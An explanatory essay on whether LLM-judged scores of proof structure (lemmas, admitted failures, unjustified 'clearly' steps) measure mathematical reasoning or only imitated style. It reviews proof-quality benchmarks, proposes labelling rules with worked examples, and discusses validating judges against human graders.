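# Do LLM-judged measures of proof structure show mathematical reasoning or imitation of mathematicians' style?

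## What is being measured, and three explanations of a score

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write mathematical proofs, and researchers use other language models to grade the form of those proofs as well as their correctness. Three features of form matter most for this subject. Lemma decomposition is splitting a proof into intermediate results that are stated and proved separately. Giving up is stating that the problem, or some needed part of it, remains unsolved. A compressed claim is a step asserted with little or no justification, often with a word like "clearly". A score for any of these features is a reasoning-shape metric, which measures the form of a proof or an attempt but not its correctness.

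Such a score is hard to interpret. A model might produce well-organised proofs because organisation helps it solve problems, or only because most of the mathematical writing it learned from is tidy.

### Proofs, lemmas and the working behind them

A proof derives a statement step by step from accepted assumptions and earlier results. Moskowitz, a staff writer at Harvard, describes a lemma as "a theorem solved on the way to a larger proof".

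An exercise for first-year students illustrates both. The task is to prove that any n+1 integers chosen from the list 1, 2, …, 2n+1 include two that are relatively prime, meaning that they share no divisor other than ±1. The useful lemma is that consecutive integers are always relatively prime, since any common divisor also divides their difference, which is 1. The proof sorts the list into n+1 groups, {1}, {2,3}, {4,5}, and so on up to {2n,2n+1}. If two of the chosen numbers fall in the same group, they are consecutive and so relatively prime by the lemma. Otherwise, the choice takes exactly one number from every group, so it includes 1, which is relatively prime to every integer.

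In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, the mathematics professor Vatter gave this exercise to ChatGPT-5-Instant, which newer models have long since surpassed. It seemed to get the lemma every time. But it usually grouped the numbers as {1,2}, {3,4}, …, {2n+1}. This makes n+1 groups, so n+1 choices need not put two numbers in the same group, but the model argued as though they did. It either dropped the leftover number or asserted that an odd number is relatively prime to any even number, which is false for 9 and 6. Vatter calls such writing "proof-shaped filler". It has a true lemma, a named principle and a confident conclusion, so a judge scoring only layout could mark it highly.

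The written proof is the text a model presents as its answer. Many current models first generate a long stretch of working, the raw reasoning, which companies usually hide or release only in summary. The two can differ a great deal. In summaries from the stronger ChatGPT-5-Thinking, Vatter saw the model produce the same flawed proof, find the flaw when checking it, fail to repair it, and then start again and succeed. A judge that reads only the correct proof at the end does not see these earlier steps.

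Published AI mathematics is even further from the raw reasoning. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, it said that humans working with the same model had turned the model's arguments into manuscripts (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). OpenAI also released an account of how each proof was developed, but Willison (2026) notes that the model reconstructed it from reasoning that OpenAI did not publish. A score for the structure of these manuscripts therefore reflects both the search for the proof and the write-up.

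### What a judge model does

An LLM judge is a language model that reads a text under instructions and returns a label or a grade. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a study of model-written proofs, prints one of its judge prompts in full. The judge receives a problem, two proofs, and the instructions given to the proof-writing model, and must decide which proof is better. The proof-writing model was told to explain and document each step carefully, or the judge would assume it could not explain the step and lower its grade, so some of the visible care in such a proof is a response to the instructions.

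The closest existing work to a reasoning-shape metric is probably ProofRank, a benchmark of 382 competition problems. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) introduced it to grade correct proofs on qualities other than correctness. For two of its measures, a judge compares two models' proofs of the same problem and picks the one that relies less on calculation, or the one that is easier to follow. For conciseness, a strong model shortens a proof p as far as it can without changing the logic, giving a version p̃. The score is the ratio of their word counts, C(p) = |p|/|p̃|, so a proof that could lose half its words scores 2.

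LLM judges make mistakes. In *LemmaBench* (2026), human experts confirmed only 67–83% of the proofs that a judge had accepted. Even a judge that made no mistakes would still leave open the question of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what people say it measures. For example, a judge might count the lemmas in a proof perfectly, but showing that the count also measures reasoning would require separate evidence.

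Petrov and colleagues call their scores proxies, and their findings justify the caution. Models that failed on a problem often produced wrong proofs that looked elegant, so including those proofs in the comparison would have made the weaker models look better. Prompting alone could shift every score that applies to a single proof. This suggests that form is superficial, but correctness often fell somewhat when the scores shifted, so form and problem-solving may not be fully separable.

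As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have scored successive model generations on all three features. The closest, *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026), counted proved claims and unresolved attempts on 200 recent conjectures. However, each model after the first received only the conjectures that the previous one had left unresolved, so the counts are not comparable across models.

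### Three explanations of a high lemma score

If a judge finds that a model's proofs are rich in lemmas, one explanation is that the lemmas helped the model search for the proofs. Breaking a hard goal into easier ones is an old method, and good splits evidently matter to the search in at least some AI systems. *LEAP* (2026) describes an agent that writes formal proofs, meaning proofs in code that a computer can check, and uses a language model to review each proposed split into lemmas. Without the reviewer, the agent failed even after eight attempts. In one failure, it unfolded the definitions in its goal to make an intermediate lemma, folded them back up into a subgoal identical to the original, and repeated this until its budget ran out. However, LEAP builds decomposition into its procedure, and a model writing ordinary prose need not work the same way.

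The second possibility is that the structure is presentation, added afterwards to help readers. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* describes an example. First Proof was a public test built on ten lemmas that mathematicians had proved but not yet published. For some attempts, OpenAI asked the model to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented. OpenAI also went back and forth with ChatGPT on verification, formatting and style. This is not improper, since human authors often reorganise their proofs for readers, but it means a structure score on the result partly measures editing.

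The score may instead reflect imitation, meaning that the model copied the layout from its training text and the layout contributes nothing to the proof. Vatter describes students who go through such a phase, using the vocabulary and structure of proofs while losing track of what each step accomplishes. Machine-checked proofs can also contain structure that serves no purpose. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) found that 40% of OpenAI's formal proofs are larger with their intermediate claims than without them.

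The imitation explanation claims both that a model copied its habits from mathematicians and that those habits do not help it solve problems. The first claim can be true without the second, since a copied habit may still help a model solve problems, as it does for people. Finding that a model learned to write lemmas from textbooks would not show that its lemmas are useless. Some evidence also counts against wholesale copying of mathematicians. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares which other results are cited in model-written and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, and finds that AI runs resemble one another nearly twice as much as they resemble the human proofs. Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, compared AI research accounts with 58 human papers on the same 11 problems and found that the human papers devote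 much more space to methods, assumptions and limitations. But neither study counts lemmas, and a model could imitate the look of a journal article while citing quite different results.

The three explanations predict different things when somebody interferes with the structure, and it matters a lot when the interference happens.

| Explanation | Stop the model from splitting the problem while it works | Fold the lemmas of a finished proof into the main text | Replace a lemma with a false or irrelevant one |
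|---|---|---|---|
| Search | It solves fewer problems | The proof stays valid | Later steps lose their support |
| Presentation | It solves as many | The proof stays valid but is harder to follow | Later steps lose their support |
| Imitation | It solves as many | The proof stays valid and is no harder to follow | Later steps stand as before |

Editing a finished proof can show that a lemma does nothing. It can't show whether a lemma helped the model find the proof or was added to present it, because a lemma that was essential to the search may be removable afterwards. Separating those two requires an experiment on the model while it is solving the problem, or at least a look at its raw reasoning to see whether the lemma came before or after the solution. The three explanations also apply more naturally to individual lemmas than to whole models. A long proof could contain one lemma that led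 to the solution, three that were added in editing and one that does nothing, so the answer for a model is likely to be a set of proportions.

### Whether models can do mathematics is a separate question

People often confuse two questions: whether language models can do mathematics, and whether these metrics detect it when they do. By late 2026 it was fairly clear that models can do mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). Only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples, so the model did more than search for objects that disprove conjectures.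 Two months earlier, Gowers had observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that models also find proofs of difficult statements, although most of their famous successes up to then had been counterexamples.

About 45% of the papers in the release have some code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. That count comes from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete certificate at 42%. Such a check guarantees the theorem as the code states it, but somebody still has to confirm that this is the theorem in the paper. Xena found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code checks only a corollary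 from the paper. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

None of this changes the overall picture. In November Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for more than a century the most famous open problem in number theory. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how the community rushed to check it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues have serious worries about how people will use these systems, but in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) they still call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems".

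Strong results do not validate a style metric. Lean checks whether each step follows, so it will accept a lemma that contributes nothing; the circular split in *LEAP*, for example, was formally admissible. A correlation between the metric and ability would not settle much either. If the strongest models also write the most lemmas, search could explain it, but so could presentation or imitation, since a stronger model is probably better at editing and copying too. In ProofRank, most of the quality scores correlated only weakly with accuracy. Conversely, showing that a lemma score is worthless would not discredit the Riemann hypothesis proof.

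The October release is also hard to use for studying the metrics. Its manuscripts cover only the 372 problems with something to report, leaving out the roughly 3,600 others where one would look for signs of a model giving up. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* provides only 10 summaries of the model's reasoning for the whole collection.

### Senses of "genuine reasoning"

Part of the disagreement about what such scores show comes from the word "reasoning", which people use in at least three senses.

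Some judge reasoning by whether its results are reliable. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) holds that some reasoning is best seen as a behaviour that is learned by imitating others and doesn't require understanding. On this view, imitation can produce reasoning, and the test is whether the behaviour works. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, bases trust in a system on its measured reliability, but thinks mathematicians want more than reliability. Idrissi would be unsatisfied with a correct answer to a long-standing question without some grasp of why it is true.

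Others use "reasoning" to mean a process of the right kind. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues that reasoning-like output reflects statistical regularities a model has learned, and that a model without explicit logical mechanisms is not a genuine reasoner. A flawless proof would not be a counterexample, because the claim is about how the model produced it.

A third group uses "reasoning" to mean understanding that transfers. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) gives the example of a model that solves arithmetic word problems in one phrasing but struggles when the phrasing changes, which suggests it learned the question's template. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, applies a broader test of transfer to OpenAI's October release. The system might be a step towards general intelligence, or might exploit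 a domain where a computer can check the answers and have "no generality whatsoever". Marcus thinks OpenAI disclosed too little to tell.

Text alone can test the first sense. A reader or a proof checker can establish whether a written proof is correct, and enough proofs, including failures, establish how reliable the model is. A lemma count adds nothing to that. Testing transfer requires varying the problem and comparing what the model does, so the evidence comes from the design of the comparison. The process sense mostly cannot be tested, because many different processes could end in the same written proof, and raw reasoning, where available, is still text that the model produced and may not reflect the underlying computation. Yet a reasoning-shape metric appears to describe process, which is why experiments that change the structure and observe the effect matter so much.

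## Defining the features so that different readers label them alike

To test whether lemmas help a proof, people must first agree on which parts of the proof are lemmas, and one-line definitions leave a lot of room for disagreement. Anyone writing a labelling rule has to choose the unit that gets the label (a claim, an inference or a whole attempt) and say what qualifies a unit for it. They also have to settle borderline cases in advance and decide whether readers record a feature's presence, count or severity.

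A small theorem can show where readers would label the features differently. Suppose a model produces three different write-ups of the theorem that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n.

- Version A: "n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1). Lemma 1: this number is even, because n − 1 and n are consecutive, so one of them is even. Lemma 2: it is a multiple of 3, because one of any three consecutive integers is. Since 2 and 3 are relatively prime, 6 divides it."
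- Version B: "n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), and a product of three consecutive integers is clearly divisible by 6."
- Version C: "n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1). Either n − 1 or n is even, so n³ − n is even." The text ends there.

### Rules for the three features

For lemma decomposition, a sensible unit is a single claim together with its argument. The claim counts as a lemma if the writer states it separately, argues for it, and uses it in a later step. The heading "Lemma" is neither necessary nor sufficient. Version A would still have two lemmas if it began "First, the number is even, because…". If a model calls the factorisation "Lemma 1" but justifies it with only one line of algebra, it counts as a step, as does a "lemma" that merely restates the theorem. A famous result cited without proof doesn't count as a lemma either.

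Readers should record how many lemmas a proof contains, not just whether it has any, since almost any long proof has at least one. But the count depends on how finely a reader divides the text. If Version A had a single lemma, "n³ − n is divisible by 2 and by 3", one reader would count one lemma and another would count two. Allowing only one conclusion per lemma fixes this, but it splits some lemmas artificially.

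The label "giving up" applies to a whole attempt, and only when the text includes an admission that the attempt falls short. Version C is hard to label because it offers a partial result in place of the theorem without mentioning the gap. Under this definition it is not giving up. It would be if it ended "I could not show divisibility by 3", and it would contain a false claim if it ended "which completes the proof". The mathematics is the same with all three endings. It therefore seems best to give partial results a separate label, with a note of whether the text acknowledges the gap. A proof that openly assumes an unproved conjecture also counts as giving up, unless the problem allowed the assumption.

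Whether a result is partial depends on the exact statement of the problem. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly distance 1 apart. The proof shows that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) such pairs. It gives no value for δ, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that 0.014 works. Any positive δ refutes the conjecture, so the original result is complete, though a careless reader might label it partial because δ is unspecified.

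Compressed claims are the hardest of the three to label consistently, because what needs justifying depends on the reader. The unit to label is an inference, a step from what the text has established to something new. Words such as "clearly" help find candidates but can't identify compressed claims on their own, because "clearly 4 is even" omits nothing worth recording, and a text can skip a page of argument without any such word. The rule has to specify a reader, such as a first-year mathematics student, so that labelers can judge whether that reader could supply the missing reason in about a line.

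*The Open Proof Corpus* contains two different rules for this feature. The rule for its judges depends on severity. They could accept a proof that skipped a step needing little reasoning, but had to reject one that called a step trivial when it was not immediately obvious. The other rule depends only on presence. The researchers had a model list possible problems to help the human graders, and asked it to flag every step that a proof marked as trivial, "even if you think they are indeed trivial". A reader applying the second rule would always flag Version B, while a reader applying the first might accept it. The model's lists can't be used as counts either, because the researchers capped them at four issues per proof.

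Recording both a count and a severity seems safer. Severity should be relative to the problem. Version B's claim about three consecutive integers would be routine in a research paper, but here it is nearly the whole exercise.

Citing a known theorem without checking its hypotheses is often compression, though the citation alone is not. The last line of Version A relies on the fact that if two relatively prime numbers divide m, then so does their product. Without the words "relatively prime", the line would suggest a rule that fails in other cases. For example, 4 and 6 both divide 12, but 24 does not. A reader should record the omission as a mild compressed claim and note that a hypothesis went unchecked.

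With these rules, the labels come out as follows.

| Version | Lemmas | Giving up | Compressed claims | Partial result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | No | 0 | No |
| B | 0 | No | 1, severe | No |
| C | 0 | No | 0 | Yes, unacknowledged |

Version C proves evenness, but no later step uses that result, so it does not count as a lemma. Version C also has no compressed claims, which makes it look more careful than Version B by that measure, although only B reaches the theorem. A low count of compressed claims means little unless the reader knows how much of the problem the text covers.

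### Different form, same idea

Versions A and B get opposite labels for lemmas and compressed claims, but both proofs factor the expression and then use a property of consecutive integers. Anyone asked to expand the "clearly" in Version B would probably write something close to Version A.

Petrov and colleagues faced this kind of case when they grouped proofs by method. They instructed the judge to separate two proofs only if it could state what each one depends on and how the two differ. Differences in polish or detail do not count, and neither does "a cosmetic lemma that merely restates the key step". Versions A and B would therefore be in the same group. A proof by induction would be in a different group, since it uses the fact that increasing n by 1 increases the expression by 3n(n + 1), which is a multiple of 6 because n(n + 1) is even.

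For n ≥ 2, (n − 1)n(n + 1)/6 is the number of ways to choose three objects from n + 1, so it must be a whole number. The "clearly" in Version B could be short for this counting argument instead. The text doesn't show which argument was meant, and a labeller should not guess. Compressing a proof therefore hides some of the evidence about which idea the model used, as well as leaving work for the reader.

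### Which text the reader labels

One attempt at a proof can produce several texts that get different labels. Suppose the model behind Version B began with induction, wrote "I can't see why 3 divides this", then factored the expression, checked 2 and 3 separately, and wrote Version B. Its raw reasoning contains two lemmas and an admission of being stuck. The written proof has a compressed claim in place of the lemmas and omits the admission. A published summary might read "the model factored the expression and checked divisibility by 2 and by 3", which sounds like Version A.

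Readers should note which text each label describes. The rule for labelling "giving up" also needs a clause for raw reasoning, so that readers record abandoning one approach, which is a normal part of solving a problem, separately from abandoning the problem itself.

For the unit-distance result, OpenAI released the model's proof, a companion paper by outside mathematicians, and an "abridged version" of the model's chain of thought (its raw reasoning). If the abridged text admitted a failure, that would show that the model had got stuck at some point, but finding no such admission would show very little, because whoever shortened the text may have cut the dead ends. Readers can't use the companion paper instead, because people wrote it, not the model.

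Most existing schemes use only the model's final response. Petrov and colleagues never score reasoning traces, arguing that users see the final response and that closed models provide nothing else. The human annotators in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also ignored everything before the marker that ends the model's thinking. However, the paper's diagram of the judge's prompt includes a slot for the thinking process, so the judge may have read more than the humans whose labels were used to check it.

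### What existing schemes record

ProofRank, the benchmark by Petrov and colleagues, has five measures: conciseness (the ratio C(p)), computational ease (less reliance on calculation), cognitive simplicity (ease of following), diversity and adaptivity. To measure diversity, the researchers sample four solutions per problem, keep the correct ones and group them by technique. If a share pⱼ of the correct solutions falls in group j, the score is the entropy H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is 0 when all the solutions use the same technique and largest when each uses a different one. Adaptivity is how often the model produces a correct proof using a technique the researchers asked for.

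None of the five measures counts lemmas or records admitted failures. Conciseness measures padding rather than compression. The model that shortens each proof must keep every critical step, so it could remove little from either Version A or Version B. ProofRank treats scores within 10% of each other as a tie, so the two versions might well tie even though only one of them skips an argument.

ProofRank also shows why an operational rule can be better than a reader's impression. When people compared pairs of proofs, their agreement was about 85% on computational ease and 81% on cognitive simplicity, but only 58% on verbosity. The scoring gave half marks when one person saw a tie and the other had a preference, so random choices would have scored about 50%. The annotators said that proofs were wordy in different ways and that their verdicts depended on which redundant passages they noticed.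 They had also tried rating each quality from 0 to 5, but found the ratings too noisy to use.

A measure's name can also be narrower than its instructions. To label "computational ease", annotators had to choose the proof that takes longer to follow line by line, and they could consider heavy notation and undefined symbols as well as calculation. The label therefore measures something closer to reading effort than to amount of computation.

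Four of the measures correlated weakly with accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.2 and 0.4. The correlation for adaptivity was 0.89, as expected, since an adaptive proof has to be correct. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise and least computational proofs with 72.0% accuracy, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol reached 93.4%. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote proofs about 3.5 times as long as necessary and still solved 60.7% of the problems.

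Guo and colleagues label defects. Their RFMDataset contains 200 proof problems, from middle school to undergraduate level, and a judge sorts the errors in each failed proof into ten types, with a further category for anything else:

- recasting the goal as something weaker or different (Transformation Error);
- generalising from a few cases (Over Generalization);
- presenting an object that cannot exist or lacks the required properties (Invalid Construction);
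- dividing into cases that overlap or leave something out (Wrong Division);
- assuming the conclusion (Circular Reasoning);
- breaking a rule of logic or algebra (Logic Violation);
- using a theorem without establishing its hypotheses (Hidden Assumption);
- ignoring endpoints and edge cases (Boundary Neglect);
- relying on intuition or the word "obvious" (Vague Argument);
- omitting an essential component (Incomplete Proof).

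Compressed claims fall under at least three of these types. A bare "clearly" is a Vague Argument, an unchecked hypothesis is a Hidden Assumption, and a skipped argument may be an Incomplete Proof. One proof can have several labels. Averaged over ten models from 2024 and 2025, 54% of failed proofs were incomplete, 32% contained a vague argument and 28% contained a hidden assumption. The share with a vague argument ranged from 5% for one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 58% for an early version of DeepSeek-R1.

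These rates cover only failed proofs, so they cannot show how often a model compresses claims in general. If a judge accepted Version B as correct, its "clearly" would be left out of the statistics. A model could also lower its rate of vague arguments by failing more proofs in other ways, because the rate is a share of all failures. To measure style, readers need to label both correct and incorrect proofs. Giving up also has no type of its own, so an honest "I could not show divisibility by 3" and the silent ending of Version C would both count as Incomplete Proof.

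*DAG-MATH* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) turns a solution into a graph, with a node for each conclusion and arrows from the earlier conclusions it relies on. The graph has "logical closeness" if every conclusion except the last is used to reach a later one. A solution counts as perfect reasoning if its graph has logical closeness (δ_close = 1) and its final answer is correct (δ_final = 1). Each δ is otherwise 0. A model's perfect reasoning rate is the average of δ_close × δ_final over its solutions.

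Version A would fail the test for logical closeness if it stated that n divides n³ − n and never used that fact. Version B passes because logical closeness depends on whether later steps use a conclusion, not on how well the text supports it. Logical closeness is therefore almost the opposite of a rule for compressed claims, and it is the most similar of the four schemes to a rule for lemmas.

On problems from AIME 2025, an American school competition, Gemini-2.5-Flash without extended thinking gave the correct answer 52.4% of the time but had a perfect reasoning rate of 17.0%. With thinking on, the figures were 64.0% and 35.9%. Zhang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that models reach some answers by searching among possibilities rather than by strict inference. But an unused conclusion might also be a sanity check or a remark for the reader.

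The all-or-nothing condition also penalizes long solutions heavily. In a toy example, Zhang and colleagues consider two chains of L steps, one leading to the right answer and one to the wrong answer, and a model that picks a chain at random at each step. Half its solutions end correctly, but its perfect reasoning rate is only (1/2)^(L−1). They therefore also report a softer score that allows some unused conclusions. They concede that there is no unique way to divide prose into steps, though the softer score stayed between 23.8% and 25.5% across the parsing methods they tried.

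The remaining scheme depends as little as possible on layout. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts human solutions to 80 American competition problems into 217 strategy families, each defined by a "decisive reasoning move". The families are specific to each problem, so "casework" may mean different things in different problems. Two pairs of coders labelled 30 of the problems, one pair for each problem, and agreed 93.3% of the time. Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.865. The coders had often given the same strategy different names, so the names had to be matched before agreement was measured.

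One of the problems asks how many 8-cube towers a child can build from 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes, leaving one cube out. In one family of solutions, the solver matches each tower to exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, which gives 9!/(2!3!4!) = 1260. In the other, the solver splits the towers by the colour of the missing cube and adds 280 + 420 + 560. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 counted all three-colour towers and subtracted those with too many cubes of some colour, and its solution went into the second family. A stricter coder might have called that a new strategy. Yang and colleagues also revised a few families after seeing what the models wrote. This is reasonable while developing a rule, but earlier labels should then be rechecked.

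Each scheme would treat the three versions differently.

| Scheme | What gets the label | Versions A and B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofRank's grouping by method | A whole proof | Same method | Left out, since ProofRank compares only correct proofs |
| Guo and colleagues' error types | Defects in a failed proof | None for A; Vague Argument for B if the judge rejects it | Incomplete Proof |
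| Zhang and colleagues' logical closeness | Links between steps | Both pass | Links pass, but the end point is wrong |
| Yang and colleagues' strategy families | A whole solution | Same family | Invalid, so no family |

Only the error types can distinguish A from B, and only if the judge thinks B is wrong. Scores for lemmas and compressed claims measure exactly that difference, so none of the four can replace a direct label.

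### How instructions change the features

Prompts affect which of these features a proof has. *The Open Proof Corpus* warned models that unexplained steps would lower the grade. It also told them not to skip computations, to cite a theorem only if it was famous enough to have something like a Wikipedia page, and to say so if they could not prove an intermediate result. A model following these instructions would have good reason to write Version A instead of Version B, whichever it would write by default.

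Asking models for a feature does not guarantee that they will all include it, though. Despite the request to state uncertainty, only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and OpenAI's o3 produced 109 of the 114.

Petrov and colleagues adapted this prompt for ProofRank and kept the warning about grades, so it is not neutral for compressed claims, although they describe it as a neutral default. They also reran 11 models with changed instructions, which provides some of the best available evidence on how much prompts matter. A mild request for brevity lowered accuracy by a median of 5.5 percentage points, and a stronger one lowered it by 10.9. GPT-5.6-Sol lost 31.7 points under the stronger request. The requests for brevity produced compressed claims because the models began to skip difficult steps or assert them without proof.

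The size of this effect is hard to interpret for two reasons. ProofRank counts a proof as accurate only if a judge finds it complete, so some of the loss comes from the compression itself and not from a failure to solve the problem. Both brevity prompts also left out the request to admit uncertainty, and the stronger one dropped the warning about grades and the ban on skipping computations. Changing one instruction at a time would better isolate the effect of brevity.

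Asking for more rigour has less predictable effects. Guo and colleagues had three models review their own proofs and told them to reason rigorously and prove any non-trivial theorem they used. Accuracy rose from 24.5% to 28.0% for ByteDance's Doubao-1.5, but fell from 21.0% to 20.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini and from 37.0% to 32.5% for a later DeepSeek-R1. Asking for variety can also hurt performance. When Yang and colleagues asked for several strategies instead of one, Claude Opus 4.6 failed on eight problems it had solved with the simpler prompt and solved only one that it had previously failed. The other three models showed no clear change.

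Giving every model the same prompt helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. In ProofRank, the ranking of models under a shared instruction stayed close to the original ranking for five of the six style prompts, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.94. But the same prompt changed some models much more than others. On a rating scale like the one used for chess players, the mild request for brevity raised the conciseness of GPT-5.4 by 1,170 points and that of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 by only 250. If one model had more compressed claims than another under such a prompt, it might just be better at following instructions. Researchers can check for this by also labelling proofs of the same problems written under a plain prompt, and seeing whether the difference between the models remains.

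## Checking the judge

Clear labelling rules don't help much if the judge applies them badly, or applies them well to one model's proofs and badly to another's. To check for this, researchers have people label some of the same texts and compare their labels with the judge's. They have done this many times for judges that decide whether a proof is correct but rarely for judges of form, and a judge that is good at one task can be poor at the other.

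### How to validate a judge

Researchers who want a judge to measure how often several models give up should first draw a random sample of attempts from every model and have at least two mathematicians label each attempt, using the same written rules as the judge. If the mathematicians checked only the attempts the judge flagged, they would find its false alarms but not the admissions it missed. If the sample came from only one model, it would not show whether the judge mislabels attempts written in another model's style. The mathematicians shouldn't know which model wrote an attempt or how the judge labelled it.

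*The Open Proof Corpus* did much of this for correctness. Its 13 graders, who had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked anonymised proofs. About a third of the proofs in the pilot phase, and about a tenth overall, had two graders each. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions would not have prevented them. The graders saw lists of possible problems generated by o4-mini, one of the judges under test. To check for bias, the researchers compared how often o4-mini's verdicts matched the graders' before and after they introduced the lists, and found no significant difference. Withholding such lists would still be safer for compressed claims, because a grader who has one may not look for skipped steps that it omits.

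Once the expert labels exist, the researchers should compare them with the judge's labels separately for each feature, since an average could hide that the judge finds lemmas easily but misses most compressed claims. They should also run the judge several times on the same texts, reword its prompt without changing the rule, and try a judge from another developer. If a difference between two models disappears under any of these changes, it may well have come from the judge.

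It also helps to edit some texts and see whether the labels change when they should. The earlier proof that 6 divides n³ − n has two lemmas. Removing the "Lemma" headings, adding section breaks or typesetting the formulas differently should leave that count at two. Deleting the reason why the product is a multiple of 3, without changing the layout, should add a compressed claim. If the labels change with the headings but not when the reason is deleted, the judge is measuring layout. The other checks can't show this, because a judge that relies on the wrong cues can still be consistent and even match the experts on ordinary texts.

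### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters can agree on most texts just because a feature is very common. Suppose two experts check 200 proofs for compressed claims. Each finds at least one in 180 of the proofs (90%), and their labels match on 170 (85%). Even if their labels had nothing to do with each other, both would say "present" for about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the proofs and "absent" for about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa expresses how far they get beyond that:

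κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.17 despite 85% agreement because both experts found a compressed claim in most proofs, which made chance agreement high. Each expert found 20 proofs without one, but only 5 of these were the same proofs. If each had found the feature in half the proofs, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% would have given a kappa of 0.70.

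In *The Open Proof Corpus*, two graders agreed on correctness for 90.4% of the double-graded proofs. About 43% of the whole corpus is correct. If that also holds for the double-graded proofs, chance agreement is about 51% and kappa is about 0.80, which is good. The researchers solve 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p² to estimate that each grader was wrong about 5% of the time, which assumes that graders make mistakes independently. If some errors are so subtle that both graders tend to miss them, the true error rate is higher, and no measure of agreement would reveal it.

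Kappa is less useful for comparing models, because it depends on how common the feature is. The same judge could have different kappas on two models even if its error rates were the same on both. It is therefore better to also report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each feature and each model. Sensitivity is the share of texts with the feature that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of texts without it that the judge leaves unflagged.

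### Judges of correctness

On competition problems, the best judges come close to human graders. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 test proofs, or 90.8% when the researchers took the majority verdict of five runs. GPT-4.1, the weakest judge, matched it on 61.4%. Rejecting every proof would have scored 64%, because only 36% of the test proofs were correct.

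LLM judges do worse on university mathematics. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026), 48 experts graded five models' proofs for 272 problems, and seven judges then graded the same proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. Stronger models have come out since, so these error rates are probably out of date.

In the same study, DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of all proofs, closer to the experts' 67.7% than any other judge's rate. But it passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the sound ones. These errors partly cancel in the overall rate: 0.677 × 0.877 + 0.323 × 0.396 ≈ 0.722. A rate of giving up could look right for the same reason, even if the judge were wrong about many individual proofs.

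LLM judges grade more accurately when they have something to compare a proof with. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had five experts grade 435 proofs from 0 to 7. More than one expert graded 41% of the proofs, and their grades were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. Without problem-specific guidance, OpenAI's o3 gave grades that were off by 1.68 points on average and 0.92 points too high on average. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, the average error fell to 0.96 points and the grades were no longer too high on average.

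Gonzalez and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing the marking criteria made little difference. When they gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter set, which penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them, its correlation with the experts' grades went from 0.69 to 0.67. This is compatible with Ma and colleagues' result, which came from comparing guidance with no guidance rather than two sets of guidance. It's still a bad sign for using a judge to detect compressed claims, because the stricter criteria targeted something very similar. But the experts graded only under the more lenient criteria, so nobody knows how far the grades should have fallen.

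Most judges were too generous in combinatorics, but several were harsher than the experts in complex analysis, apparently because the experts accepted standard steps that a proof left implicit. A judge this harsh would report too many compressed claims in complex analysis, so a model that worked on more complex analysis problems would look worse.

### Prompts and surface cues

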